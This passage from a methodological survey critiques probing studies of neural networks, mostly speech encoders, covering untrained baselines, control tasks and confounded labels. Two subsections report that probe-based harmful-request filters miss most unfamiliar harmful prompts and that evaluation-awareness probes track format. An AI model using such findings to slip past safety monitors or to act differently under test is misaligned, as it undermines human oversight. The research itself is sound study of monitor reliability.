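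Shrivastava and colleagues also replaced the recurrent layers in either the encoder or the decoder of a speech recogniser with random ones and trained the rest of the system. The word error rate on clean English speech fell slightly with a random decoder, from 6.8 to 6.3 per cent, but rose to 32.2 per cent with a random encoder. A random encoder evidently preserves a good deal of information about the words, but in a form the rest of the recogniser cannot use well. Probing is a much easier task, since a probe only has to extract one property.

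### Two ways of measuring phonemes

The most thorough early test of this baseline on speech models is by Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*. They looked for phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words in a language, in three networks and their untrained copies:

- a Transformer recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, with a word error rate of 2.6 per cent on clean speech
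- a recurrent network trained to match photographs with spoken captions
- a recurrent recogniser trained on the same captions, with a similar encoder and a word error rate of 24.4 per cent

They used linear probes and representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. Whereas probes predict labels, RSA measures whether items that are similar by one standard, such as their phonemes, are also similar by another, such as their hidden states.

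For whole utterances, Chrupała and colleagues calculated the similarity of two phoneme sequences by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. "Cat" and "cap" differ in one of three phonemes, so their similarity is 0.67. "Dog" shares no phonemes with either, so its similarity to both is 0. Suppose the cosine similarities of the hidden states are 0.9 for "cat" and "cap", 0.4 for "cat" and "dog", and 0.5 for "cap" and "dog". The RSA score is the correlation between the phoneme similarities (0.67, 0, 0) and the hidden-state similarities (0.9, 0.4, 0.5), which is 0.98. A real analysis uses thousands of pairs.

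Basic RSA has no weights to train, so it cannot memorise labels. But it treats all directions in the hidden state alike. If phonemes occupy only a few directions and the speaker's voice dominates the rest, a linear probe can find the phonemes while the RSA score stays low.

Chrupała and colleagues applied both methods to single frames and to whole utterances. On single frames, the probe predicted the current phoneme, and RSA counted two frames as similar only if they had the same phoneme. On whole utterances, the probe predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in the recording. They reduced each utterance to one vector by averaging its frames, either equally or with learned weights. The learned weights gave more erratic results.

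| Network | Probe on single frames | RSA on single frames | Both methods on whole utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer recogniser | Clear gap between trained and untrained | Low scores, little gap | Clear gap |
| Recurrent image matcher | Scores close at every layer | Low scores, little gap | Clear gap from the first recurrent layer |
| Recurrent recogniser | Much like the image matcher | Low scores, little gap | Clear gap, with higher probe scores than the image matcher |

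A researcher using only the frame-level probe would have concluded that training barely affected how the recurrent networks encode phonemes. The untrained recurrent networks also scored much higher in their upper layers than in their lower ones, while the untrained Transformer's scores were similar across layers. Chrupała and colleagues suggest that each random recurrent layer mixes in a little more of the neighbouring sound, which helps to identify a phoneme, while a random Transformer layer mixes in frames from the whole recording at once, which doesn't help.

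Three studies published between 2017 and 2019 trained classifiers to predict phonemes from the hidden states of speech networks, but none reported results for an untrained copy of the network. Their scores are still evidence that phonemes were decodable, but differences in scores between recurrent layers may partly reflect the architecture rather than training.

Chrupała and colleagues recommend always reporting an untrained baseline, and using whole-utterance methods alongside frame-level probes because the whole-utterance methods are more sensitive to learning. Some of that sensitivity arises because the hidden states of the untrained recurrent networks averaged to nearly zero over an utterance, which destroyed information that the single frames had contained. The large gap between trained and untrained networks on whole utterances therefore shows that training made phoneme information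 survive averaging, not that the untrained network lacked it.

The image matcher raised another problem, because captions of similar photographs tend to share words and therefore phonemes. Chrupała and colleagues checked whether similarity between hidden states still helped to predict phoneme similarity after accounting for similarity between the photographs. It still helped substantially in the upper layers.

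### A model trained on sounds other than speech

An untrained copy can show that training mattered, but not whether the network had to learn from speech. In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues tested this by comparing a HuBERT model trained on speech with one trained on non-speech audio. They also included a model with random weights and a log-Mel spectrogram with 80 frequency bands.

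Their test relies on English speakers treating two different sounds as the same phoneme, /p/. The "p" in "peak" is aspirated, while the "p" in "speak" is not and sounds much like the "b" in "beak".

| Word | Phonetic label (how it sounds) | Phonemic label (its role in English) |
|---|---|---|
| peak | aspirated | p |
| speak | unaspirated | p |
| beak | unaspirated | b |

Martin and colleagues trained one linear probe on the phonetic labels and another on the phonemic ones, and did the same for "t" and "d" and for "k" and "g". The recordings came from a single speaker reading about 27,000 real words and 10,000 invented ones. A probe might solve the phonemic task by detecting the "s" in "speak", so they added a third class of other sounds that follow an "s" and precede a vowel.

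Both trained models came close to a perfect score on both tasks in their Transformer layers. The untrained model did far worse there, though still better than chance. Training made a large difference, but it did not have to be training on speech. Near-perfect decoding of "p" and "b" is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything about English, or even about language. Encoding short bursts of noise, such as aspiration, would also help a network predict hidden stretches of everyday sound.

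Both models scored near the maximum, so the test could hardly have revealed an advantage of speech training. Martin and colleagues therefore repeated it on hidden states compressed to a few dimensions, and this time the speech model did best. However, they chose the number of dimensions separately for each model, using 16 for the speech and untrained models but only 8 for the non-speech model. This difference could account for some of the speech model's lead over the non-speech model.

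The untrained network also exposed a weakness in the test. Martin and colleagues expected it to do better on the phonetic task, which follows the sound more closely, but both it and the non-speech model did better on the phonemic one. A random network cannot have learned which sounds count as the same phoneme in English, so the recordings themselves must contain cues to the phonemic labels. Martin and colleagues suggest that this speaker's "b" may differ from the "p" in "speak" more than usual. Because of these cues, the speech model's phonemic score is weak evidence that it represents an abstract category.

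### Recent speech studies

*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) also used a non-speech baseline. The researchers trained six wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models on 831 hours of Dutch and compared them with a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of non-speech sounds. They measured nine kinds of structure, using RSA for acoustics and word meaning and other methods for the rest.

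De Heer Kloots and colleagues describe the training of one wav2vec 2.0 model in the most detail. Most of its linguistic measures overtook the baseline after about 10,000 training steps, but part of speech took about 25,000 and sentence structure about 50,000. Many scores had been rising from the start, so without the baseline the model would seem to have been learning linguistic structure much earlier. The study did not include a model trained on another language, so its results separate the effect of training on speech from that of training on other sounds, but they don't show whether training on Dutch in particular matters.

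Checkpoints saved early in training can serve a similar purpose to an untrained network. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and probed them with small MLPs along the way. These are the F1 scores at the best layer, with ranges covering both models:

| Property | After 100 steps | At the end of training |
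|---|---|---|
| Pitch above or below the speaker's median | 0.74 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Boundaries between phonemes | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76–0.79 |
| Position of word stress | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Phoneme identity, 38 classes | 0.18 | 0.76–0.83 |

Guessing would score about 0.5 on pitch, so about two-thirds of the final gain over guessing was present after 100 steps. But phoneme identity depended almost entirely on training. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the models acquire properties close to the acoustic surface first. "Acquire" may be the wrong word for pitch and boundaries, because the probe could already recover most of this information from an almost untrained network. Tanibata and colleagues acknowledge that architecture and input statistics may explain part of these early scores, and that they lack a non-speech model to test this.

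Other recent studies omit the untrained baseline, which matters more for some conclusions than for others. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke, 2026) tested whether hand-built measures of pitch, loudness and timing still help to detect when a speaker has finished. The measures helped a lot when added to a spectrogram but very little when added to a recogniser's hidden states. This practical result holds whether or not the encoder learned to represent these cues.

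Their explanation, that the encoder has absorbed the cues, would be stronger with a comparison to an untrained copy of the encoder. A linear probe reconstructed the hand-built measures with a median R² of 0.33 from the spectrogram and 0.53 from the encoder's first group of layers. Part of that rise may not depend on training, because an MLP probe already reached 0.40 on the spectrogram. Some of the information therefore only needed a nonlinear step, which random layers also provide.

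The omission is more serious in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2026) because the paper's main claim is about architecture. In the 24 trained speech encoders it probed, phonemes were easiest to decode at an average of 21 per cent of the network's depth in Conformers, which add convolutions to the usual Transformer layers, and 49 per cent in ordinary Transformers. The paper attributes the difference mainly to architecture, but the models also differed in training data and objective.

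Roll and colleagues note that a controlled experiment would require training models from scratch, which takes a lot of compute. Probing untrained copies of the 24 encoders would be an easier first step. If phoneme accuracy also peaked earlier in the untrained Conformers, the architecture alone could produce at least part of the pattern. If not, the difference would have to come from training, though architecture could still affect what the models learn. The untrained copies would also provide a baseline for the scores. The best phoneme probe for Whisper large-v3 was only 6.3 per cent accurate with 39 classes, and an untrained network might do as well.

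### How this baseline differs from a control task

Some researchers treat untrained networks and control tasks as interchangeable. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) predicted the genre of a text from the hidden states of Mistral-7B, with F1 scores of up to 0.98 on one dataset and 0.71 on another. They compared these scores with those from a copy of the model with random weights, and called this comparison a control task. They reasoned that if the trained model scored higher, the probes must rely on "true representations" rather than spurious correlations.

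That does not follow. A trained model may simply be better at encoding a spurious clue, such as a topic that happens to be common in one genre. It may also make individual words or speakers easier to recognise, which helps a probe that memorises their labels. A control task can detect this kind of memorisation, so it is worth using both. There are four possible outcomes:

| Selectivity | Gain over untrained network | What the result supports |
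|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Training made the property easier to decode, and memorised labels do not explain the probe's score |
| High | Small | The property is decodable without memorising labels, but the input and architecture account for most of the score |
| Low | Large | Training changed the hidden states, perhaps only by making words or speakers easier to recognise |
| Low | Small | The probe may have memorised labels, using differences that were already in the input |

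The linear part-of-speech probe that Li and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had high selectivity and a large gain, since it was less than half as accurate on a copy of the model with random weights.

Even within one model, the gain can vary greatly between properties. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models written descriptions of technical drawings. Linear probes had F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.72 when predicting how two parts of a drawing were related, for example whether two lines were parallel, and 0.72 to 0.74 when predicting whether the whole drawing had too few, enough or too many constraints. On copies of the models with random weights, probes scored 0.48 to 0.55 on relations and 0.68 to 0.69 on constraint status. Training therefore added about four times as much to the relation scores, even though the trained models' scores were slightly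 higher on constraint status.

Probes may score only slightly higher on a trained network than on an untrained one even when training achieved a lot. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes on a network that designs molecules. On a measure of how drug-like a molecule is, the probes scored 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with an untrained one, although only the trained network could design good molecules. The paper concludes that the probes were insensitive to what training had accomplished.

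A large gain over the untrained network can also mislead. If the random layers destroyed information that was easy to decode from the input, the trained network may only have preserved it. Researchers should therefore compare the trained network with the input as well as with its untrained copy, as Martin and colleagues did with the spectrogram.

Probe scores can also vary from one random copy to another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. It proposes using randomised networks as the null hypothesis in a statistical test, since a probe can easily beat chance without beating an untrained network. Suppose a researcher trains the same probe on the trained network and on 19 random copies, and the trained network gets the highest score. If training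 made no difference, this would happen only one time in 20.

Such a test can establish that training affected the score, but not that the effect was large. If the random copies all score between 0.680 and 0.684, a trained network scoring 0.69 would pass easily, even though the untrained copies score almost as high.

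## Labels confounded with something else

A probe can have high selectivity and outperform a probe on an untrained network without detecting the property it is named after. Voiced sounds, for example, are usually louder than unvoiced ones, so a probe for voicing could succeed by using loudness alone. Loudness is a confound here because it varies with the label and could produce the same score. A control task that gives each word a random label would not expose this, because random labels are unrelated to loudness. The probe would do well on voicing and badly on the control task, so its selectivity would be high.

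### Properties the model had no use for

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a network encodes a property because its task requires it. They trained models on data in which the property was useless. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Tense seems relevant to this, since "she left" does not follow from "she will leave".

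Ravichander and colleagues took the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A model trained on these pairs gains nothing by telling past from present. They called this a control dataset and built two more, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same models on random samples of MultiNLI of the same size. A control task changes the labels in the probing dataset (D_P in Belinkov's notation), whereas a control dataset changes the original dataset (D_O), so the researcher has to retrain the model.

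These are the results, in per cent, for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence. The probe was an MLP with 200 hidden units, and guessing would score 50.

| Property | Probe, ordinary training data | Probe, property held constant | Main task, ordinary training data | Main task, property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.5 | 65.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
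| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 66.2 | 67.1 |

Holding the property constant hardly changed the probe's accuracy, which fell by at most 2.6 points across all four models and three properties. Memorised words cannot explain the scores, because the words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences did not appear in its test sentences.

Most of the information came from the model's initial word embeddings, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, probing accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. A researcher who probed only the finished model would have attributed information from the pretrained embeddings to training on the inference task. The same mistake is possible with a speech recogniser built on a self-supervised model such as wav2vec 2.0.

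The control datasets probably included some present-tense pairs, because the automatic procedure for labelling tense agreed with existing labels on only 89 per cent of sentences. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of a's and b's begin with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The network solved the task perfectly. A probe trained on its hidden states classified strings by whether they contained a "c" with 90.3 per cent accuracy, although the task did not require this information. Smaller networks retained less of it.

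Ravichander and colleagues then tried to remove information about the "c" from the network. They trained a second classifier to detect the "c" while adjusting the network's weights to make that classifier fail. The classifier's final accuracy was below 50 per cent at every setting, yet a new probe trained afterwards still detected the "c" at least 94 per cent of the time. One classifier's failure is therefore poor evidence that information is gone.

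### When each class comes from its own dataset

Confounding is worst when each class comes from a different source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 250 questions from each of three benchmarks to the language model Qwen3-14B. They treated LogiQA 2.0 as a test of deduction, ARC-Challenge as a test of induction, and αNLI as a test of abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations). A linear probe on the last token of the question predicted the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy at layer 32 of 40.

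The probe also passed a permutation test, in which none of 5,000 random shuffles of the labels produced a score close to the real one. But every deductive question came from LogiQA, so the probe could have learned to recognize LogiQA rather than deduction. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject, and αNLI questions have two answer options while the others have four. When Sahoo and colleagues left out αNLI, the probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options was not the only cue.

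Their main evidence is a residual test. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict each hidden state h from a set of format features f, and kept what the regression could not predict:

r = h − ĥ(f)

The features were the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. A probe trained on the residuals scored about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3. Sahoo and colleagues concluded that format explained all of the separation.

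The test cannot support that conclusion, because one of the removed features, the source, is identical to the label. Suppose the three classes average 2, 5 and 8 along some direction in the hidden states. Regressing out the source subtracts each class's average, so all three classes then average zero. A linear probe can then barely separate them, whether the original averages differed because of format or reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this in their limitations and suggest that future work remove only the option count and response length.

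Their figure of 33.3 per cent accuracy for predicting the type of reasoning from the number of options alone is probably wrong too. Two options always mean αNLI, so a classifier could get that third of the questions right and, by guessing, half of the rest, for a total of 67 per cent.

Two further experiments tested whether the model's behaviour showed different kinds of reasoning. Its written reasoning matched a description of the intended type in 42.5 per cent of cases, slightly above chance. Pushing the hidden states from one class towards another corrected 40 per cent of wrong answers, against 32 per cent for random pushes, but this test used at most 15 questions. The study shows that perfect accuracy in such a design is not evidence of separate reasoning types, but it does not settle whether the model has them.

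### Subtracting phonemes from words

A residual test is more informative when the removed feature differs from the label. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) applied one to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. A linear probe on these models' best layers can identify words with over 90 per cent accuracy, but it might only be recognising phonemes, since a sequence of phonemes nearly always identifies the word.

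Huo and Dunbar used a regression to predict each frame's hidden state from its phoneme, subtracted the prediction and probed the remainder for words. In other versions, they removed the phoneme together with one or both of its neighbours. They fitted the regression without frames where this sequence made up or contained the entire word, because otherwise the subtraction would also have removed information about the word.

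Removing single phonemes left the pattern across layers unchanged. Removing three-phoneme sequences lowered accuracy considerably in most layers, but in the best layers the probe still identified words of three to six phonemes with accuracy much higher than the 50.3 per cent expected from guessing the most common word for each sequence. Huo and Dunbar concluded that these layers encode words partly independently of the local sounds.

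They also checked whether the phoneme information was gone. In HuBERT's ninth layer, a phoneme probe's accuracy fell from 86 to 28 per cent, still above the 11.6 per cent it would get by always guessing the most common phoneme. In the last convolutional layer, accuracy rose from 46 to 78 per cent after the attempted removal. When they didn't first rescale the hidden states to equal variance, it rose to 100 per cent.

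Subtracting a separate vector for each phoneme can add information about the phoneme label, because the label determines which vector is subtracted. If a phoneme's vector is slightly off, every frame of that phoneme receives the same error, which a probe can easily detect where hidden states otherwise vary little. Huo and Dunbar suggest that the cause is instead a difference in how the hidden states of different phonemes are spread out. Either way, a researcher has to probe the residuals for the removed property before drawing conclusions from them.

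The word result may have its own confound. The recordings contained 8,217 different words in only about five hours of speech, so many words must have occurred just once. A probe can identify such a word only if it was trained on other frames from the same utterance. Accuracy above 90 per cent therefore suggests that frames from the same spoken word were in both the training and test data. The probe could then have recognised the stretch of audio, and could still have done so after phonemes were removed. Putting all frames from each recording in either the training or the test set would show whether this happened.

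### Harmful requests and their wording

Testing a probe on data from a new source can reveal a confound that nobody had thought of. Several research groups have proposed probes as safety filters that detect harmful requests to a language model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless ones, then tested them on three others. These are some of the results, in per cent correct, after training on ForbiddenQuestions (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless):

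| Model | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 98.8 | 90.6 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The probe on Gemma-3-27b missed every harmful request in HarmBench. The probes classified nearly all unfamiliar requests as harmless, so they scored well on Dolly, whose requests are harmless. Probes trained with BeaverTailsEval as the harmful dataset instead did somewhat better, detecting between 10.5 and 43.4 per cent of the new harmful requests.

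Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences. On data from the same sources as its training data, it was 84 to 100 per cent accurate, usually above 95. Such counts are therefore enough for high accuracy on these datasets, but this does not prove that the probes used the same cues.

In a second, more direct test of the cues, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the new ones as harmless. When GPT-4o then reworded these harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The rise is consistent with the probes relying on phrasing, but it does not show that they detected harmlessness, because they tended to label any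 unfamiliar wording harmless.

Three of the same models correctly judged whether a request was harmful at least 96.5 per cent of the time on HarmBench and AdvBench when asked directly, so they could evidently make the distinction that the probes had missed. Wang and colleagues regard superficial pattern-matching as inherent to probing, because probes on other layers and an MLP probe failed in similar ways. But all these probes were trained on datasets in which harmfulness was correlated with phrasing, so the training data could be the cause.

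### Breaking the link in the training data

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers have looked for it by training probes on benchmark questions and real user requests, but these also differ in format, since benchmark questions often have lettered answers. To separate purpose from format, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, added two kinds of prompt to the training data: tests that look casual, and user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests.

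| Prompts | Correct answer | Trained on the usual two kinds | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe's predictions followed the format almost perfectly. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but the design doesn't establish this. The casual tests all came from one dialogue collection and the user requests all from another, so the probe could have learned to recognise those sources. Testing it on prompts from sources absent from its training data would be a fairer check.

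A variant of the control task can expose this kind of confound if it leaves the test set unchanged. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes that need no classifier training. Researchers subtract the average hidden state for one kind of prompt from the average for another, then use the resulting direction to score a separate test set of 400 prompts. In the standard set for evaluation awareness, a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, ranks an evaluation prompt above an ordinary one 99.3 per cent of the time.

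For the control, Noël randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, so the resulting direction had no consistent relation to testing. The test set kept its real labels and its differences in format. For four models, these directions scored 70 to 116 per cent of the published results. One reason is that each score is the best of 24 or more layers, so even a random direction can score well by chance.

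Noël also built 36 directions by varying how the prompts announced a test or ordinary use, while keeping the rest of the text the same. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. A study using only one pair of wordings could therefore have reported that test awareness increases with model size or that it decreases.

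Speech researchers can remove some confounds in advance by choosing suitable recordings. De Heer Kloots and colleagues took all their test recordings from one male reader of Dutch audiobooks, so differences between speakers could not affect any measure, though the results may not hold for other voices. They also compared word meanings only within a part of speech, since nouns resemble other nouns in grammar as well as meaning.

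### Sentence structure or just words?

Syntax is hard to separate from vocabulary and sentence length. Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree of phrases within phrases, whose depth is the largest number of nested levels. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, and words such as "because" and "which" often introduce an extra level. A probe could therefore predict depth fairly well from length and vocabulary alone.

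Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023), in *Wave to Syntax*, measured how much of this explanation applies to speech models. They averaged the hidden states of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and two models trained with images over each utterance, and used ridge regression to predict tree depth from the averages. They trained the same kind of probe on the number of words and on a bag-of-words vector. A bag of words contains no information about word order, so it is identical for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

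Tree depth was easiest to decode from the middle and later layers. Adding the word count to the hidden states improved the middle layers' predictions enough to beat the bag-of-words score. For a second probe, Shen and colleagues deleted the words from the trees and compared whole trees by the proportion of structure they shared. On this measure, the middle layers of the speech models came close to BERT, although BERT was ahead overall. Models that had also learned to transcribe did better on tree depth than models trained only on audio.

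Shen and colleagues inferred from the comparison with the bag of words that most of the syntactic information in speech models is tied to words. That is plausible, but similar scores can come from different information. A speech model could encode rhythm and pauses that reveal phrase boundaries but identify words less reliably, and so score no higher than the bag of words. Conditional probing avoids this problem for one confound at a time by giving the probe both the word and the hidden state.

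### The encoding probe

Three years later, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden states from many known properties at once, a method long used in neuroscience to model brain activity. They gave it five sets of features for every frame:

| Feature set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measures of the sound at that moment, such as pitch, loudness and vocal-tract resonances |
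| Phonetics | The estimated probability of each phone |
| Speaker | The speaker's identity, with one column per person |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical relation, depth of the word and of the whole tree, position in the sentence, number of words |
| Lexicon | A fastText vector of 100 numbers for the word |

Put the features of all frames in a matrix Y and the hidden states of one layer in a matrix X. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise

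‖X − YW‖² + α‖W‖²

where α sets the penalty on large weights. The measure of error on held-out frames is unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that the features fail to predict:

UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of the squared errors, and SS_tot is the sum of the squared distances from the average hidden state. Shen and colleagues then removed one feature set, fitted the regression again and recorded how much UV rose, which measures what that set contributes beyond the others. They also removed sets in pairs, because removing only one of two sets that contain the same information would leave UV unchanged.

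An invented example shows why this can disagree with an ordinary probe. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers with a total variance of 100. The first varies with the phone (variance 90) and also contains noise (variance 9). The second is +1 for one speaker and −1 for the other (variance 1). With both features, UV is 0.09. Removing the speaker feature raises it only to 0.10, while removing the phone feature raises it to 0.99. An ordinary probe can identify the speaker perfectly from the second number, but it confuses some phones because of the noise.

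#### Speakers and phones

Shen and colleagues took about 230,000 frames from 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks and held out a fifth of the frames for testing. An ordinary linear probe on wav2vec 2.0 identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy at the twelfth layer and the phone with 70.3 per cent accuracy at the ninth, the best layer for each task. Both figures are averages of per-class accuracy.

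The encoding probe showed a larger contribution from phonetic features than from the speaker, although these percentages might suggest the reverse. Removing the phonetic or acoustic features raised UV more than removing the speaker did, at every layer of the original model and of a version trained for speech recognition. In the recogniser, the speaker contributed less than in the original model, and the phonetic features contributed more in the upper layers.

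The speaker labels appear to overlap only slightly with the acoustic and phonetic features. If the overlap were large, the labels would add little. Shen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the speaker from those features, and it was right only 7.1 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 0.4 per cent.

They also trained a third version of wav2vec 2.0 to identify speakers. In its last four layers, the full set of features explained most of the variance, but UV rose almost to 1 without the speaker labels. The phonetic features contributed almost nothing there, although an ordinary probe could still decode phones above the baseline rate. The ordinary probe alone would have shown that phone information remained in these layers, but not how little of their variation it explained.

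#### Syntax and words

For syntax, Shen and colleagues compared two versions of wav2vec 2.0 with BERT. In all three models, removing either the word vectors or the syntactic features raised UV, and removing the word vectors raised it more. Both increases were larger in BERT than in the speech models, and larger in the recogniser than in the original wav2vec 2.0. Shen and colleagues conclude that vocabulary does not account for all the syntactic information in these models. This qualifies the conclusion of *Wave to Syntax*, but most of that information could still be tied to words.

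The evidence that syntax adds something beyond words is weaker than it looks. A linear classifier correctly predicted part of speech from the fastText vectors only 62.8 per cent of the time, although most English words have one usual part of speech. The part-of-speech labels may therefore supply information about the word itself that the regression could not extract from the vectors. A stricter test would give every word its own column, as the speaker features already do for every speaker.

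Two of the six syntactic features, the word's position and the number of words, describe length and order more than grammar. Part of speech is also related to pronunciation, because words such as "the" and "of" are usually short and unstressed. The acoustic features cover only the current moment, so they may not fully capture these differences. Removing the syntactic features one by one would show which produced the rise in UV.

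#### How far the comparison can go

The ranking of feature sets depends partly on their size. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic set, the lexical contribution fell to about 57 per cent of its original value. With ten numbers it fell to 29 per cent. They therefore trust comparisons of one feature set across models more than comparisons between sets. Shuffling a feature set instead of deleting it produced nearly the same curves, so the smaller number of inputs after a removal did not cause the results. Resampling the frames with ten other random seeds changed the average differences very little.

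The choice of features also affects the results. Phone probabilities explained more of the hidden states than a single phone label per frame did. Ridge regression cannot attribute anything to a feature that Shen and colleagues left out, such as background noise, and may attribute that feature's effect to a correlated one. It also misses nonlinear relationships, and read audiobooks are an easier case than spontaneous or noisy speech.

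As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the encoding probe is observational and cannot show what the model does with any of these features. The share of variance doesn't show this either, because a later layer could amplify a direction that accounts for 1 per cent of the variance and ignore one that accounts for half.

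## What probes find in speech recognition encoders

*Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Belinkov and Glass, 2017) was among the first studies to probe a recogniser in which a single network turns a spectrogram into letters. In older systems, engineers trained a separate component to recognise phones. The newer network learned only from transcripts, so nobody knew whether it would develop anything like phones. Doing so could help it with English spelling, where it has to learn, for example, that the "g" in "bought" is silent.

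### Phones in early recognisers

Belinkov and Glass probed DeepSpeech2, a CTC model with two convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers and an output layer for 29 symbols, trained on 1,000 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. They ran TIMIT recordings through the frozen network, labelled each frame with one of 60 phones and trained an MLP probe with 500 hidden units on each layer. A classifier that always predicted "s", the most common phone, would have been 7.25 per cent accurate.

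The probe decoded phones fairly well from the spectrogram. Accuracy rose to its peak after the first convolution and dropped sharply after the second. It climbed again through the recurrent layers, reaching 33.7 per cent at the fifth, then fell near the top. For most classes of sound, the probe did worse on even the fifth recurrent layer than on the spectrogram. Affricates, such as the "ch" in "chip", were an exception, perhaps because recognising them takes more context.

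The design of the convolutions partly explains the drop in accuracy at the second one. Each convolution moves forward two steps at a time, which halves the number of frames. After two convolutions, each vector represents a 40-millisecond step, and the probe has 233,916 training examples instead of 988,012. Each vector also depends on at least 0.3 seconds of sound, which usually spans several phones. When Belinkov and Glass ran the convolutions without skipping steps, the second one still caused a large drop, but accuracy fell less in the top layers.

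The rise in accuracy at the first convolution may be partly due to the probe's larger size there. A spectrogram frame has 161 numbers and the first convolution's output has 1,952, so the same MLP design has about nine times as many weights at the convolution. A linear probe scored lower but showed similar trends across layers, and adding neighbouring frames to the probe's input raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points without changing the overall pattern.

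A smaller version of DeepSpeech2 had a word error rate of 15 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the larger version, but its best recurrent layer had higher phone accuracy, at 37.8 per cent. Phone accuracy in the upper layers was therefore a poor indicator of how well the model transcribed speech.

Two years later, Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019), in *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, repeated the experiment with the smaller design on English audiobooks, English talks and Arabic television. The same rises and falls appeared in all three. They then tested two explanations for the drop at the top. If the last layer had exchanged sounds for spelling, a probe for letters should not suffer there. It did suffer, though somewhat less:

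| Fall from the second-last to the last recurrent layer | Phonemes | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| English talks | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| English audiobooks | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Arabic television | 12.9% | 10.6% |

The fall at the top layers was only about a fifth smaller for letters than for phonemes, so spelling explains little of it. The other explanation was that upper layers replace local detail with information from further away. Probes for phonemes up to three places earlier did only moderately worse than probes for the current phoneme, so the hidden states preserved earlier sounds. But performance still fell at the top layers for most earlier and later phonemes, and the cause remained unclear.

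Neither study probed an untrained copy of its model. Chrupała and colleagues later found that phoneme scores also rise through the layers of untrained recurrent networks, so the rise in DeepSpeech2 may be partly due to its architecture. Architecture less easily explains why scores fall near the top of the network.

### Does the speaker fade with depth?

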